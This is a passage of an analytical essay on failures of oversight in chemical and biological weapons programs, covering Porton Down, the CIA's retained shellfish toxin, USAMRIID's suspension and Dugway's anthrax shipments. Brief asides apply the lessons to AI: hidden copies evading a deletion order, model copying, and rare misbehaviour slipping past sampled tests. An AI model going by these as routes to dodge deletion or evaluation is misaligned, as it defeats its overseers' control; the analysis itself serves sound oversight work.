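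Research on volunteers resumed under tighter procedures. By 1984 a local committee and usually a board under the Army's Surgeon General reviewed proposals, and the board had to include someone from outside the Army. GAO found that the written explanations for all 104 experiments it examined covered the basic elements of informed consent. This was progress, but GAO did not establish whether researchers had actually informed every volunteer, and the 1953 rules had also seemed adequate as written. The Army did not begin to fix the gaps in Edgewood volunteers' records until June 1980, more than four years after the inspector general had described them.

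Medical care for the former subjects took even longer. In 1975 the Army's chief of medical research admitted to Congress that he had no money to monitor their health, as Dickerson (2015) reported for NPR. Veterans eventually sued, and an appeals court ruled for them in June 2015, forty years after the tests ended. The Army then asked for a rehearing.

### The death of Ronald Maddison

Scientists at Porton Down, the British government's chemical defence laboratory in Wiltshire, began testing the nerve agent sarin on volunteer servicemen in October 1951. On 27 April 1953 one of them, John Patrick Kelly, fell into a coma but recovered. The scientists cut the dose by a third and continued. On 6 May, ten weeks after Wilson signed his memorandum, the smaller dose killed Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old Royal Air Force mechanic who had been offered 15 shillings to take part.

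The coroner held an inquest soon afterwards, behind closed doors on grounds of national security, and recorded a verdict of misadventure, in effect an accident. Other volunteers could not read the evidence and decide whether they still wanted to take part. Porton Down continued its experiments on people for decades.

The case reopened in 1999, when a former serviceman's allegations led Wiltshire police to investigate experiments at Porton Down between 1939 and 1989. In the investigation, later named Operation Antler, thirteen investigators interviewed more than 700 former servicemen or their relatives over five years. Some said Porton Down had tricked them into taking part. The police sent several cases to prosecutors, who brought no charges.

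In 2002 the High Court quashed the original verdict on Maddison's death and ordered a new inquest. This time the hearings were public, and in November 2004 the jury found that he had been unlawfully killed. That verdict means the killing had no lawful excuse, but an inquest does not normally name the person responsible. The Ministry of Defence challenged the verdict, but in 2006 accepted it on the ground of gross negligence. Two years later the ministry paid £3 million to 360 other Porton Down veterans without admitting liability.

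### Which remedies changed conduct

Of the three remedies, only the American law was designed to prevent injuries. It came 20 months after the sheep deaths and required officials to complete a set of steps before the next test. The law has obvious gaps, but open-air testing of nerve agents did not resume. The procedure probably helped most by forcing officials to notify people who could object and who would remember Skull Valley.

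A superior under political pressure ordered the suspension at Edgewood, which changed conduct at once. The inspector general explained in detail why good rules had failed, which the Army needed to know to avoid repeating the mistake. It is harder to say who deserves credit for the later reforms, because the Army had started some of them before the investigation and Congress was watching the rest. Congress's attention also faded. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (1996) record that Congress had once required an annual accounting of chemical and biological tests on people and later dropped the requirement.

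The second Maddison inquest came 51 years after Maddison's death, too late to protect the men who followed him into the laboratory. It mainly established the record, but it also gave his family a public finding of wrongdoing that they had never been able to get from the ministry. The Utah ranchers received money much sooner, but thirty years later the Army still had not accepted responsibility.

Later investigations also depend on whether records were kept. Records of Porton Down's volunteers survive from 1942 onwards, which gave the police names to trace. Edgewood's investigators had to work without contracts, which clerks had probably thrown away, and with medical files that had never mentioned the experiments.

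## The poisons the CIA kept after a presidential order

Poor records also hampered an investigation of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which in 1970 kept a supply of poison that President Nixon had ordered the government to destroy. In May 1975 CIA staff searched a storeroom and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. A CIA official later said the shellfish toxin could kill at least 14,000 people. That September a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, devoted its first public hearings to the case. The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976) contains the testimony and the surviving documents.

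### A project few people knew about

Fort Detrick in Maryland was the Army's centre for biological weapons research. In May 1952 the CIA agreed with the Army's chief chemical officer that a unit there, the Special Operations Division, would do research for the agency. The project, code-named MKNAOMI, cost about $3 million over 18 years. One early aim was to give agents who risked capture a quicker means of suicide than the cyanide pill. Gary Powers, the pilot whom the Soviets shot down in 1960, carried a pin treated with shellfish toxin but did not use it. The project had offensive aims too. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, brought a dart pistol to the hearings and agreed that it was a weapon for killing people, though he knew of no case of the agency using it. By the late 1960s little remained of the project except a stockpile, which cost $75,000 a year to maintain.

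According to *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (1975), only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the work at Fort Detrick, and they wrote little down. The Army's staff there knew little about their customer, the CIA. Charles Senseney, an engineer at Fort Detrick, supplied the agency with darts for putting guard dogs to sleep. The launchers came back empty, but nobody told him what had happened to the darts, and he never asked. CIA officers used a cover name at Fort Detrick. Robert Andrews, a Pentagon adviser who testified about the Army's records, said investigators had great difficulty working out who had been involved.

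### What Nixon ordered

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the country's biological research to defence. On 14 February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The White House announced that he had ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research.

The National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, sent these decisions to the departments in two memoranda. Memorandum 35 went out on the day of the first announcement and Memorandum 44 on 20 February 1970. Both were addressed to the director of the CIA, among others, but neither mentioned the agency's own stock. Memorandum 44 required the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of existing toxins, and a committee of senior officials to review the *military* toxin programs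 every year. It did not require the CIA to count its stock, destroy it or confirm that it had done so.

The officials who prepared the president's decision may not have known that the CIA had any poisons. Richard Helms, the agency's director in 1970, told the Church Committee (1975) that the CIA would not normally have disclosed such a secret activity to the National Security Council's study group. He did not recall mentioning it to Nixon or to Henry Kissinger, who signed the memoranda.

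The Pentagon turned the president's decisions into a series of written orders. On 9 January 1970 it told Fort Detrick's laboratories to list their biological agents, and in February it extended the order to toxins. In November 1972 the Army reported that it had destroyed the national stockpile, at a cost of $15 million. Senator Charles Mathias said that staff had repeated the destruction three or four times, which many scientists thought excessive. The small laboratory stocks of toxin got less attention, and Andrews could find no record of how the Army had disposed of them. Fort Detrick had also sent toxins to more than 60 outside institutions, some of them abroad, and the Pentagon learned the extent of this only from the Senate committee.

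### The draft memorandum and the two cans

Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, drafted a memorandum about the stockpile for Thomas Karamessines, the head of clandestine operations, to sign and send to Helms. Dated 16 February 1970, it listed ten disease agents, including anthrax and smallpox, and six toxins, including 5.193 grams of shellfish poison. Gordon noted that the inventory the Army was using to plan the destruction left out the CIA's stock, but that the Army might destroy it anyway. If Helms wanted to keep the capability, Gordon recommended moving the stock to a private research centre in Baltimore, which had already agreed to store it.

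Investigators found only an unsigned carbon copy, and both Karamessines and Helms said they had never seen the memorandum. Gordon told the Church Committee that his superior Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the Technical Services Division, had decided not to send it. Gordon said he then went to Fort Detrick, ended the project and left the stock for the Army to deal with. Some days later, by his account, Senseney telephoned and offered to return the shellfish toxin before the Army listed it for destruction. Gordon discussed the offer with his project officer and a technical consultant, then accepted it without telling any of his superiors.

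Other witnesses gave different accounts. Senseney recalled his division chief telling a colleague to pack the toxin because the CIA wanted it back. He supposed that someone senior at Fort Detrick had contacted the agency first, but had no direct knowledge. Colby said the toxin was already at the CIA when a superior told the branch chief to have Fort Detrick destroy the agency's materials, and that the branch chief passed on the instruction without including the toxin. Colby did not name the branch chief, but Gordon held that post. If Colby's version is right, Gordon knowingly left the toxin out of the order to destroy the agency's stock.

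The toxin's ownership is also unclear. The CIA's share was supposed to be about 5 grams, but Fort Detrick delivered nearly 11 in two cans. The labels gave an inventory date of 18 February 1970 and the code "P600", the Army's account number for work the CIA paid for. Andrews inferred that all of it belonged to the CIA, while Gordon thought the surplus had been the Army's. The division's inventory, dated 17 February, showed only a little over 2 grams of shellfish toxin, and Andrews agreed that the 11 grams should have been on it. So a written order to count everything had not been enough to ensure a complete count either, perhaps because the same division did the counting and handed over the cans.

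### Who had received the order

Helms testified that he and Karamessines agreed to end the program and told Gottlieb so in person. He had known both men for years and considered the conversation "as good as writing it in letters of blood". Because he believed all the CIA's biological weapons were at Fort Detrick, he never had anyone search the agency's own buildings. When Church asked who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms answered that he had read about it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else".

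Karamessines had understood that the CIA itself might hold a small amount, and said he had told Gottlieb to return it for destruction. According to Karamessines, Gottlieb later reported that he had done so. Gottlieb, the only link between the men who remembered giving the order and the man who said he never got it, did not testify at the public hearings.

Gordon said nobody in the CIA had told him to destroy anything. He knew of the president's policy from the public announcements and had not seen Memorandum 44. This did not surprise Helms, because the memorandum was classified secret and he would not have expected it to go further than Karamessines. Gordon also said that if he had been ordered to search for biological agents, he would have been "a darned fool" not to look in the storeroom.

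Gordon also argued that the order did not apply because shellfish toxin was a chemical and not a biological agent. Senator Walter Mondale rebutted this by reading out the White House announcement, which described toxins as chemical substances, and Memorandum 44, which covered toxins whether produced biologically or by chemical synthesis. Gordon's own draft had listed the shellfish poison as a toxin and mentioned that Nixon's decision now included toxin weapons. His second argument, that the order bound only the Department of Defense, was slightly stronger, because the memorandum referred to military programs and gave the work to the defense secretary. But Helms and Colby both thought the order applied to the CIA, and Gordon had taken the toxin from a military laboratory that was about to destroy it.

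Colby said the branch chief kept the toxin because he thought it senseless to destroy something so costly and difficult to make. Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal inquiry, thought the technical staff "could not bear to have it destroyed". That is believable, but nobody did any research with the toxin during its five years in storage. Gordon acknowledged in a sworn deposition that he and his colleagues had discussed whether some future administration might want such material to kill people, although he called the conversation philosophical. They probably kept the toxin partly as a reserve weapon.

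### A tip from outside the project

In 1973 James Schlesinger, then the CIA's director, told employees to report any past activity that might be questionable, and his successor, Colby, repeated the instruction. In late April 1975 an officer who had no direct part in the project mentioned the agency's link with Fort Detrick, and two others who knew about the project supplied more information. Colby had never heard the project's code name, but one of his officers remembered it, which helped staff find the files. The files did not show whether the toxin had been destroyed, so staff searched the CIA's laboratory storage and found it on 20 May in a vault of about 8 by 10 feet.

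(Colby also credited the retired branch chief with "the initial lead", and did not explain how that fitted with the tip from an outsider.)

The CIA handled the discovery well. It told the White House and the chairmen of the four congressional committees that then oversaw it, and in June it told Church's committee. But about 15 people had been able to enter the vault over the years, and nobody had reported the toxin. Colby said he could not be absolutely sure that there were no poisons in other vaults. Four months after the discovery, the agency had not tested the substance and was relying on the labels and what its staff remembered.

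The CIA's inquiry also had limits. Stevens could speak to former employees only if they were willing, and the agency avoided questioning them at length to avoid accusations of shaping their testimony. Colby first told the senators that some records had apparently been destroyed, and mentioned a memorandum on the subject between Helms and Gottlieb. He corrected both statements in a letter dated the same day. He wrote that records of the CIA's drug program had been destroyed in January 1973, but that he had no evidence the Fort Detrick files had been destroyed, unless they were among the drug records. He also wrote that, as far as the agency knew, the memorandum did not exist.

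### One official or the whole system

Colby called the decision the mistake of "a middle-grade officer" and said the right controls seemed to have existed but nobody had applied them. Helms could remember few other cases of disobedience in 25 years. Some evidence supports this view, as Pentagon records indicated that Fort Detrick had destroyed the rest of the CIA's stock, and Stevens found no sign of a secret instruction to keep the toxin. Helms also denied that compartmentation was to blame, saying, "Maybe human communication was at fault, but not compartmentation."

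Church said the case showed "how elusive the chain of command can be" in intelligence work, and called for tighter internal controls, better records and more accountability up to the White House. Mondale said the committee had seen the same pattern in other matters, where subordinates claimed higher authority, their superiors denied knowing, and no document established who was right.

The committee's view explains more of the evidence. Gordon did make the choice, and his own draft makes an honest misunderstanding hard to believe. But he did not act alone, since two colleagues agreed with him and Army staff packed the cans. Compartmentation also mattered more than Helms allowed. So few people knew what the CIA had at Fort Detrick that hardly anyone could have noticed when some of it was not destroyed, and the president's advisers could not write an order to fit a stockpile they had not heard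 of. Senior officials had missed more than the toxin. A 1967 CIA memorandum described a covert test of how a biological attack might spread through the New York subway, and noted that the results could be used offensively. Helms and Karamessines both said they had been unaware of the study.

### What a verified order would have needed

Gordon needed a written instruction saying that the order covered toxins and applied to everything the CIA owned, wherever the agency kept it. Someone from outside both his branch and the Army division should then have counted the stock in both places and compared the total with records of what the Army had made, received and given away. Without that comparison, an inventory showing 2 grams looked acceptable. Independent witnesses could have watched the destruction and signed for the amount. Helms should have been required to report the result to the White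 House by a set date, and an inspector could have checked the storerooms without warning some months later. An order to delete an AI model would need similar steps, and a hidden copy is much easier to overlook than two cans in a freezer.

The scientists also needed a legitimate way to object. The president's policy allowed defensive research, and shellfish toxin had medical uses. After the discovery, academic centres asked Colby not to destroy the toxin, and the committee voted unanimously to suggest that he consider donating it to properly supervised laboratories. If Gordon had been able to apply for an exemption in 1970, a senior official could have refused or approved a recorded quantity for a stated purpose. The draft memorandum was close to such an application, but it stayed in the Technical Services Division.

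Helms warned that a secret organisation that put everything in writing would come to "a resounding halt". That may be true of some operations, but the argument is weak here because Nixon had announced this policy publicly, and a few cleared people could have checked the stock without revealing that it existed. Later in the same hearing, Helms said that, knowing what he now knew, he would have issued the directive in writing.

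### What Congress changed

The committee also investigated assassination plots and spying on Americans, so the toxin was only a small part of the reason for the reforms that followed. Congress had been a reluctant overseer until then. Mathias remembered members who said, "Don't tell me, I do not want to know." Senseney said that many members had even seen displays of the division's weapons.

A law of December 1974 already required the president to find that a covert operation was important to national security and to report it to the relevant committees of Congress, which numbered six by the time of the hearings. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. In 1980 Congress limited the reporting to these two committees but widened what the agencies had to report, requiring them to keep the committees "fully and currently informed"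 and to tell them about illegal activities. Since 1991 the law has also required presidents to approve covert action in writing. Congress added that rule after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua.

These duties would have helped only partly in 1970. An agency's leaders cannot report a violation they do not know about, and Helms and Karamessines said they did not know about this one. But a permanent committee with its own staff could have asked the CIA for proof that it had complied.

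The CIA already had an inspector general in 1970, but the director appointed him. In 1989, again because of Iran-Contra, Congress created a statutory inspector general for the agency, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and who reports to the intelligence committees as well as to the director. This made the office more independent, but independence alone might not have exposed the toxin. The CIA's in-house inspector general had already described the Fort Detrick capability in a 1963 report. When Stevens began asking about it, people who should have known told him that it was less serious than the report suggested, and he admitted that he had not pursued it as vigorously as he might have.

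## A civilian regulator inside a military laboratory at Fort Detrick

When Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons, nobody outside the Army and the CIA was responsible for counting what Fort Detrick held. Civilian inspectors now check the dangerous pathogens there, and in July 2019 they stopped the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) from working with any of them. The laboratory develops vaccines, drugs and tests against biological weapons and natural diseases. Congress gave the inspectors most of their powers after five people died in 2001 from anthrax letters that the FBI attributed to one of the laboratory's scientists.

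### The anthrax letters

The letters went to news organisations in New York and to two senators in Washington. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 people who developed anthrax that October and November, including the five who died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at USAMRIID, was responsible. He killed himself in July 2008 after learning that he would face charges, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, finding that Ivins had acted alone. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

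Much of the scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores, labelled RMR-1029, that USAMRIID had kept since 1997. The spores in the letters belonged to a widely shared laboratory strain called Ames but included several mutant varieties. Scientists developed tests for four of the mutations, and the FBI collected Ames samples from laboratories around the world. According to CIDRAP's *NRC*, a news report on the review, eight of the 947 samples tested contained all four mutations, and all eight reportedly came from the flask, one by way of another laboratory.

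The National Research Council found that these results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not explored rigorously. The FBI's instructions had also been too vague to ensure that every laboratory prepared its samples the same way. The council concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. Even conclusive proof that they came from the flask would not have identified the person responsible. The council had no mandate to judge Ivins's guilt, and the FBI replied that it had always relied on the investigation as a whole.

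### Who may hold a select agent

Congress acted years before the FBI named Ivins, building on a small program it had created in 1996 after someone obtained plague bacteria by mail order. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the original Federal Select Agent Program covered only transfers, so a laboratory that never shipped anything did not have to register. Two laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the program to anyone who possesses or uses a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten animals and plants.

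A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax must first apply for registration, and the FBI must vet its staff. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets its certificate, which lasts three years at most. The laboratory must write safety and security plans, train its staff, keep records of its stocks and appoint a "responsible official" to ensure that it follows the rules. Inspectors may return without warning to check documents and workspaces and interview staff. One or two inspectors can finish a simple site in a day, while a complex one can take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks. If they find serious faults, the program can suspend the laboratory's registration, and it may not use select agents until it gets the registration back.

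The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016) reported 347 registered organisations, nine of them in the department. Those nine were subject to the same rules as a university.

### The unlisted vials

In January 2009 a spot check at USAMRIID found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that should have held 16. The institute's commander, Colonel John Skvorak, halted most research with select agents the next month. He told staff in a memo, quoted in The Scientist's *Security woes halt Army research*, that the probability of more unlisted vials was "high".

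Staff at the institute had been checking their stock by taking each item in the database and confirming that they could find it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. The Army and the Pentagon wanted them to take each vial and confirm that it was in the database. The first method misses unlisted vials, so a box with 16 listed vials and four extra ones would pass.

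Staff searched 335 freezers and refrigerators between February and late May. They found more than 9,200 unlisted vials, in addition to about 70,000 recorded items, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. Some contained the agents of Ebola, plague, anthrax and botulism, and others held blood serum from the Korean War. Most came from researchers who had retired or left. The institute destroyed about half and recorded the rest.

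The institute's deputy commander said that nothing was missing. He could only have known this about the listed vials, because no record would have shown whether someone had taken an unlisted one in earlier years. The Los Angeles Times' *Biodefense Lab on the Defensive* reports that a former USAMRIID virologist made a similar complaint in 1988, when he told a Senate investigation that two quarts of chikungunya virus had disappeared from his laboratory.

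An Army spot check exposed the problem, although a civilian regulator had overseen the institute for years. The Army had introduced the checks in December 2008 because of the FBI's finding about Ivins. In October 2008, it had also begun stricter screening of people with access to select agents, including medical and mental health evaluations and drug tests.

### A failing waste water plant

The events that led to the 2019 closure began at the plant that sterilised the institute's waste water. Laboratory staff were meant to disinfect infectious liquids with chemicals before pouring them away, and the plant then heated the waste water to kill anything that had survived. By 2018 the plant was 65 years old and its tanks leaked. A replacement costing more than $30 million had failed beyond repair two years earlier. *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways*, an excerpt from Alison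 Young's 2023 book, describes how operators tried to keep the basement tanks only half full because they leaked near the top.

After storms in May 2018, rain and unsterilised waste flooded the basement. CDC inspectors spent two days at Fort Detrick and let USAMRIID resume some of its research. Three days later an outdoor tank overflowed, and an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilised waste water sprayed out near an open storm drain. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, reported the spill. Workers checked, saw no leak and did nothing. The base responded only when the employee sent photographs the following week.

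USAMRIID then tested for pathogens and said it had found none. It took five swab samples about a week after the spill, when it had already rained. The CDC approved the test plan but left the testing to the institute. Young thinks the risk of infection was probably low, but no independent party established that.

The CDC had inspected the plant every year without reporting its decay. The head of its select agent program, Samuel Edwin, had spent eight years at USAMRIID, where he was the responsible official. He told Young that he had not known of any leaks or corrosion while he was there. After the spill, the CDC set up a task force and adopted a new policy on laboratory wastewater.

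### What the CDC found in 2019

With the steam plant out of action, USAMRIID had to sterilise its waste water chemically. A spokeswoman told Research Professional News that the new system made laboratory work much more complicated and that staff had not followed the procedures properly. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019, and on 15 July the agency ordered the institute to stop its work with select agents. It also suspended the institute's registration.

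The inspection documents that ABC7 obtained rate each violation by severity. The inspectors rated these as serious:

- Someone without a respirator had repeatedly leaned or stepped into a room where colleagues were working on a primate on a necropsy table. The CDC wrote that this "resulted in a respiratory occupational exposure to select agent aerosols".
- Staff had propped open a door while removing large amounts of hazardous waste, so contaminated air could have reached people who normally wore no respirators. The CDC said the institute had "systematically failed" to apply safety procedures that matched the risks.
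- The institute had not properly checked that workers understood their training. Video showed people breaking the rules they had learned.

Lesser violations included handling waste without gloves, cracks in surfaces that should have been sealed, and, ten years after the vial count, an inaccurate inventory for one toxin.

The following April, the U.S. Army (2020) said that employees' health had never been at risk. That is difficult to reconcile with the CDC's description of an exposure. The Army also said that no infectious agent had been found outside the containment areas, which does not conflict with the inspectors' findings.

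In 2019, the CDC refused to explain the closure, citing national security. The findings became public that November only because the *Frederick News-Post* obtained them. Maryland's senators and the local congressman complained that the Army had never formally notified them of the order, according to *Van Hollen, Cardin, Trone Press Army for Answers on Shutdown*, from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office.

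### Eight months to reopen

The CDC told Army Times that the suspension would last until USAMRIID had corrected the deficiencies (*The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine*, 2019). Both the CDC and the Army set benchmarks that the institute had to meet. Inspectors returned in November and allowed a partial restart, but Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. After another visit, the CDC restored the registration in full on 27 March 2020, more than eight months after its order.

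It is unclear how much research the institute lost and how much it only postponed. The closure put at risk a $22 million project with a medical school, another university and two companies to develop antibody treatments for four lethal viruses. The National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Effect of USAMRIID shutdown on research at Fort Detrick unclear* reported at the time that nobody could say how the closure would affect the project. Research on the new coronavirus continued throughout because that virus was not a select agent. This was useful in 2020, but it also means that the CDC could not stop work on a dangerous new virus until the virus was added to the select agent list.

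The closure also cost the institute money. Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020) reports that the Pentagon froze $104 million for USAMRIID and another Army laboratory, citing the CDC's order and possible financial mismanagement at both. About 71% of the money was still on hold when the institute reopened, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020). By then the institute's supporters in Congress were pressing for the release of the rest because of the pandemic.

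### Why the Army had to stop

The CDC's power came from the way Congress wrote the law. Most American rules on biological research apply only to federally funded projects (Batalis, 2024, *Anticipating Biological Risk*), but every organisation that holds a select agent must register. Congress made no general exception for the armed forces. Because the work is illegal without a registration, the CDC could act without first persuading the Pentagon or winning a court case. The CDC is also part of the Department of Health and Human Services, so the Army could not order its inspectors to change their conclusions.

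The military's own inspectors were a poor substitute for an outside regulator. In 2016, after the discovery that Dugway had been shipping live anthrax for years, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that some of the department's laboratories had been inspected irregularly or not at all. But an outside regulator is not always stricter than a laboratory's owner. In 2008, GAO compared security at five maximum-containment laboratories and found that the CDC had approved two with weak controls. The other three were better protected because of rules set by the agencies that owned or controlled them.

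USAMRIID was also relatively easy to regulate. Its existence was public, it published information about its research and accidents, and its inspectors knew what to look for. The closure is therefore weak evidence that a civilian agency could stop work in a compartment it had never heard of.

### Complaints about the regulator

Many laboratories think the inspectors spend too much time on paperwork. Staff told GAO about reviews to check that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Experts GAO consulted also criticised the hours inspectors spent counting vials. A thief could take a tiny amount from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged. The National Research Council found that, if the FBI was right about the flask, someone must have grown new spores from its contents for the anthrax mailings. An inventory of AI models would have a similar weakness, since a thief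 can copy a model and leave the original in place.

The critics have a good case that the program puts security ahead of safety. Between 2003, when reporting thefts became compulsory, and 2017, laboratories reported no thefts but had several serious accidents. APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the program for security, and admitted that locks were much easier to check than safe working habits. Counting vials still has some value, as the 9,200 vials showed, but it could not have prevented the exposure in 2019, which inspectors found only by watching how people worked.

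Delays made the burden worse. In 2016 the CDC took up to 224 working days to issue an inspection report, and more than a quarter of its reports missed the 30-day target. A slow report can leave a hazard uncorrected. One laboratory said it lost a grant because the program took over a year to approve a change to its registration.

Other critics think the regulator is too close to the laboratories. The CDC and APHIS run high-containment laboratories themselves, and the CDC had accidents with anthrax, bird flu and possibly Ebola in 2014. The two agencies had agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, but GAO found that APHIS led at least three inspections in 2015 that the CDC should have led. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the change in the agreement. Britain avoids this conflict of interest by giving the job to an independent health and safety agency.

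In response to these criticisms, the program had by September 2020 adopted a procedure to stop either agency from leading inspections of its own laboratories, commissioned an outside review of the program's independence, and begun to schedule inspections according to risk. GAO eventually marked all 11 of its recommendations as implemented, although the program remained inside two agencies that run laboratories.

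Edwin's move from USAMRIID to the CDC raises a similar concern. An inspector who has worked in such a laboratory knows where problems are likely to be, but may also trust former colleagues too readily. The years of missed decay at the steam plant are consistent with that concern, as is the CDC's decision to let the institute test its own spill. But the same program later closed the institute's most dangerous laboratories for months, which a regulator determined to protect it would have been unlikely to do.

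## Live anthrax shipped from Dugway for twelve years

From 2004 to 2015, a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world, according to GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018). Its staff had certified the bacteria as dead. The civilian inspectors who closed USAMRIID in 2019 had the same powers over the Dugway laboratory, but neither they nor the Army's own inspectors found the error. A private company found it in May 2015, when live anthrax grew from a sample it had received. There are no known infections.

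### Why anyone ships dead anthrax

Killed anthrax spores still have the outer shell that detectors and diagnostic tests respond to, so developers can use them to test equipment without keeping a live pathogen. Dugway produced them in bulk for the Critical Reagents Program, a Pentagon supplier of biological materials for research. Some went to allied governments so everyone could test equipment on the same material and compare results.

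Dugway's staff irradiated each lot of spores, then checked a small sample for growth. If nothing grew, they issued a "death certificate". The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) counts 86 lots that passed this test between 2004 and 2015. After the company's discovery, Dugway used a new method from the CDC to retest the 33 lots it still had and found live spores in 17. The other 53 could not be retested, so the true number of live lots may have been higher.

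Tracing the samples took months. In early June 2015, the CDC listed 74 shipments to 52 laboratories, according to findings reproduced by the Department of Defense Inspector General. By late July the Pentagon knew of 86 laboratories that had received live samples directly, and the CDC had found another 106 that had received them from one of those 86. The final list covered all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

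The samples were liquid and contained very few live spores, which helps explain why nobody fell ill. Thirty-one people received preventive treatment. *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016) records the House Energy and Commerce Committee's July 2015 hearing on the shipments. Marcia Crosse of GAO told the committee that the same kind of mistake with a highly transmissible strain of influenza could start an epidemic.

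### A certificate that ended regulation

The Select Agent Program's registration rule covers even a single live anthrax spore but exempts dead anthrax. Dugway's certificate therefore both assured customers that a sample was safe and exempted it from the program's oversight. The CDC required laboratories to use a validated method of killing anthrax and to test the result, but each laboratory did its own testing. Daniel Sosin, a senior CDC official, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the program did not review every procedure at every laboratory, and that in hindsight it should have addressed this procedure.

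When CDC inspectors did examine Dugway's method in 2015, they found that nobody had validated it for different quantities and concentrations of spores. The written procedure did not account for some lots containing many more spores than others.

Dugway had no national standard to copy. The Pentagon's four laboratories that killed anthrax used four different methods and reported to four chains of command. All four relied on "kill curves", graphs of how many spores survive a given dose of radiation, but they treated their spores under conditions that the experiments behind the curves had not covered. The subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, compared this to microwaving a dozen cups of coffee for the time needed for one.

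This shortage of science cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three laboratories had the same problem and none of their surviving batches contained live spores. According to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, Dugway handled the largest quantities of anthrax and tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share of the four laboratories.

### What a 5% test can miss

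Suppose 10 live spores remain in a lot and staff test 5% of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part. The chance that all 10 are there is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the lot will probably pass. In general, if staff test a fraction *f* of a lot that contains *n* live spores, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Live spores in the lot | Chance of a miss, 5% tested | Chance of a miss, 10% tested | Chance of a miss, 50% tested |
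|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% | almost zero |

A 5% test is therefore fairly good at catching a lot with 60 live spores but poor at catching one with 10. Dugway's lots had low concentrations of live spores, but the number in each lot is not public, so these figures are only illustrative.

The calculation assumes that the spores are spread randomly and independently. If all 10 stick together in a clump, the chance of a miss rises to 95%. The calculation also assumes that every live spore in the tested part grows and that somebody notices. But radiation can injure a spore without killing it, and an injured spore may grow too slowly for the test to detect. If only half the live spores grew in time, the test would miss 10 spores about 78% of the time and 60 spores about 22% of the time. Dugway made this problem worse by starting its tests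 very soon after irradiation. Finally, the calculation assumes a single test, but when a lot failed, Dugway's staff irradiated it and tested it again. If the extra radiation did little, each repeat gave the lot another chance to pass by luck.

Proving that no live spores remained in a lot would require testing all of it, which would leave nothing to ship. The U.S. Army investigators concluded that the law set a standard nobody could verify, and suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. They are right about the statistics, and stating an acceptable level of risk would be more honest than requiring a zero that nobody can confirm. But an exemption based on the infectious dose would protect laboratory workers while doing little to prevent theft, because spores can multiply. At the hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith asked how anyone could be certain that a worker at one of the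 foreign laboratories had not grown more anthrax from a live sample. David Hassell, the Pentagon official in charge of chemical and biological defence, conceded that the samples could have served as a starting culture, though he said the recipients were trusted allies, most of which already did such work.

The same formula applies to rare faults in AI. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 uses, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen uses will miss the problem about 74% of the time.

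### Eight years of warnings

In April 2007 Dugway sent a research facility anthrax certified as dead. The facility tested it and found live spores. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who enforces the select agent rules, established that Dugway's own test had shown live anthrax and that Dugway had ignored the result. In 2010 Dugway sent an unregistered laboratory more botulinum toxin than the rules allow, and then reported two similar shipments itself.

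Both times, the inspector general sent Dugway a letter telling it to examine and correct its practices. By July 2015 the office had imposed 20 fines totaling $2.4 million on other laboratories, but it had never fined a federal one because the money would only move from one part of the government to another. That is a reasonable argument against fines, but it meant that Dugway received no penalty beyond a letter. The CDC could have suspended Dugway's registration but did not do so until 2015.

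Dugway's staff also missed a warning in their own test results. According to BuzzFeed, officials there first told investigators that spores survived irradiation 2% to 3% of the time, but investigators found the true figure was 21%. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, said this "should have told someone that something was wrong." Sosin likewise told the committee that staff kept finding growth and sending lots back for more radiation, when they should have realised that the method's margin of safety was too small.

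Other mistakes suggested careless shipping. The Department of Defense Inspector General describes a package of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, a select agent, that left Dugway apparently labeled as a dead sample of a weakened anthrax strain.

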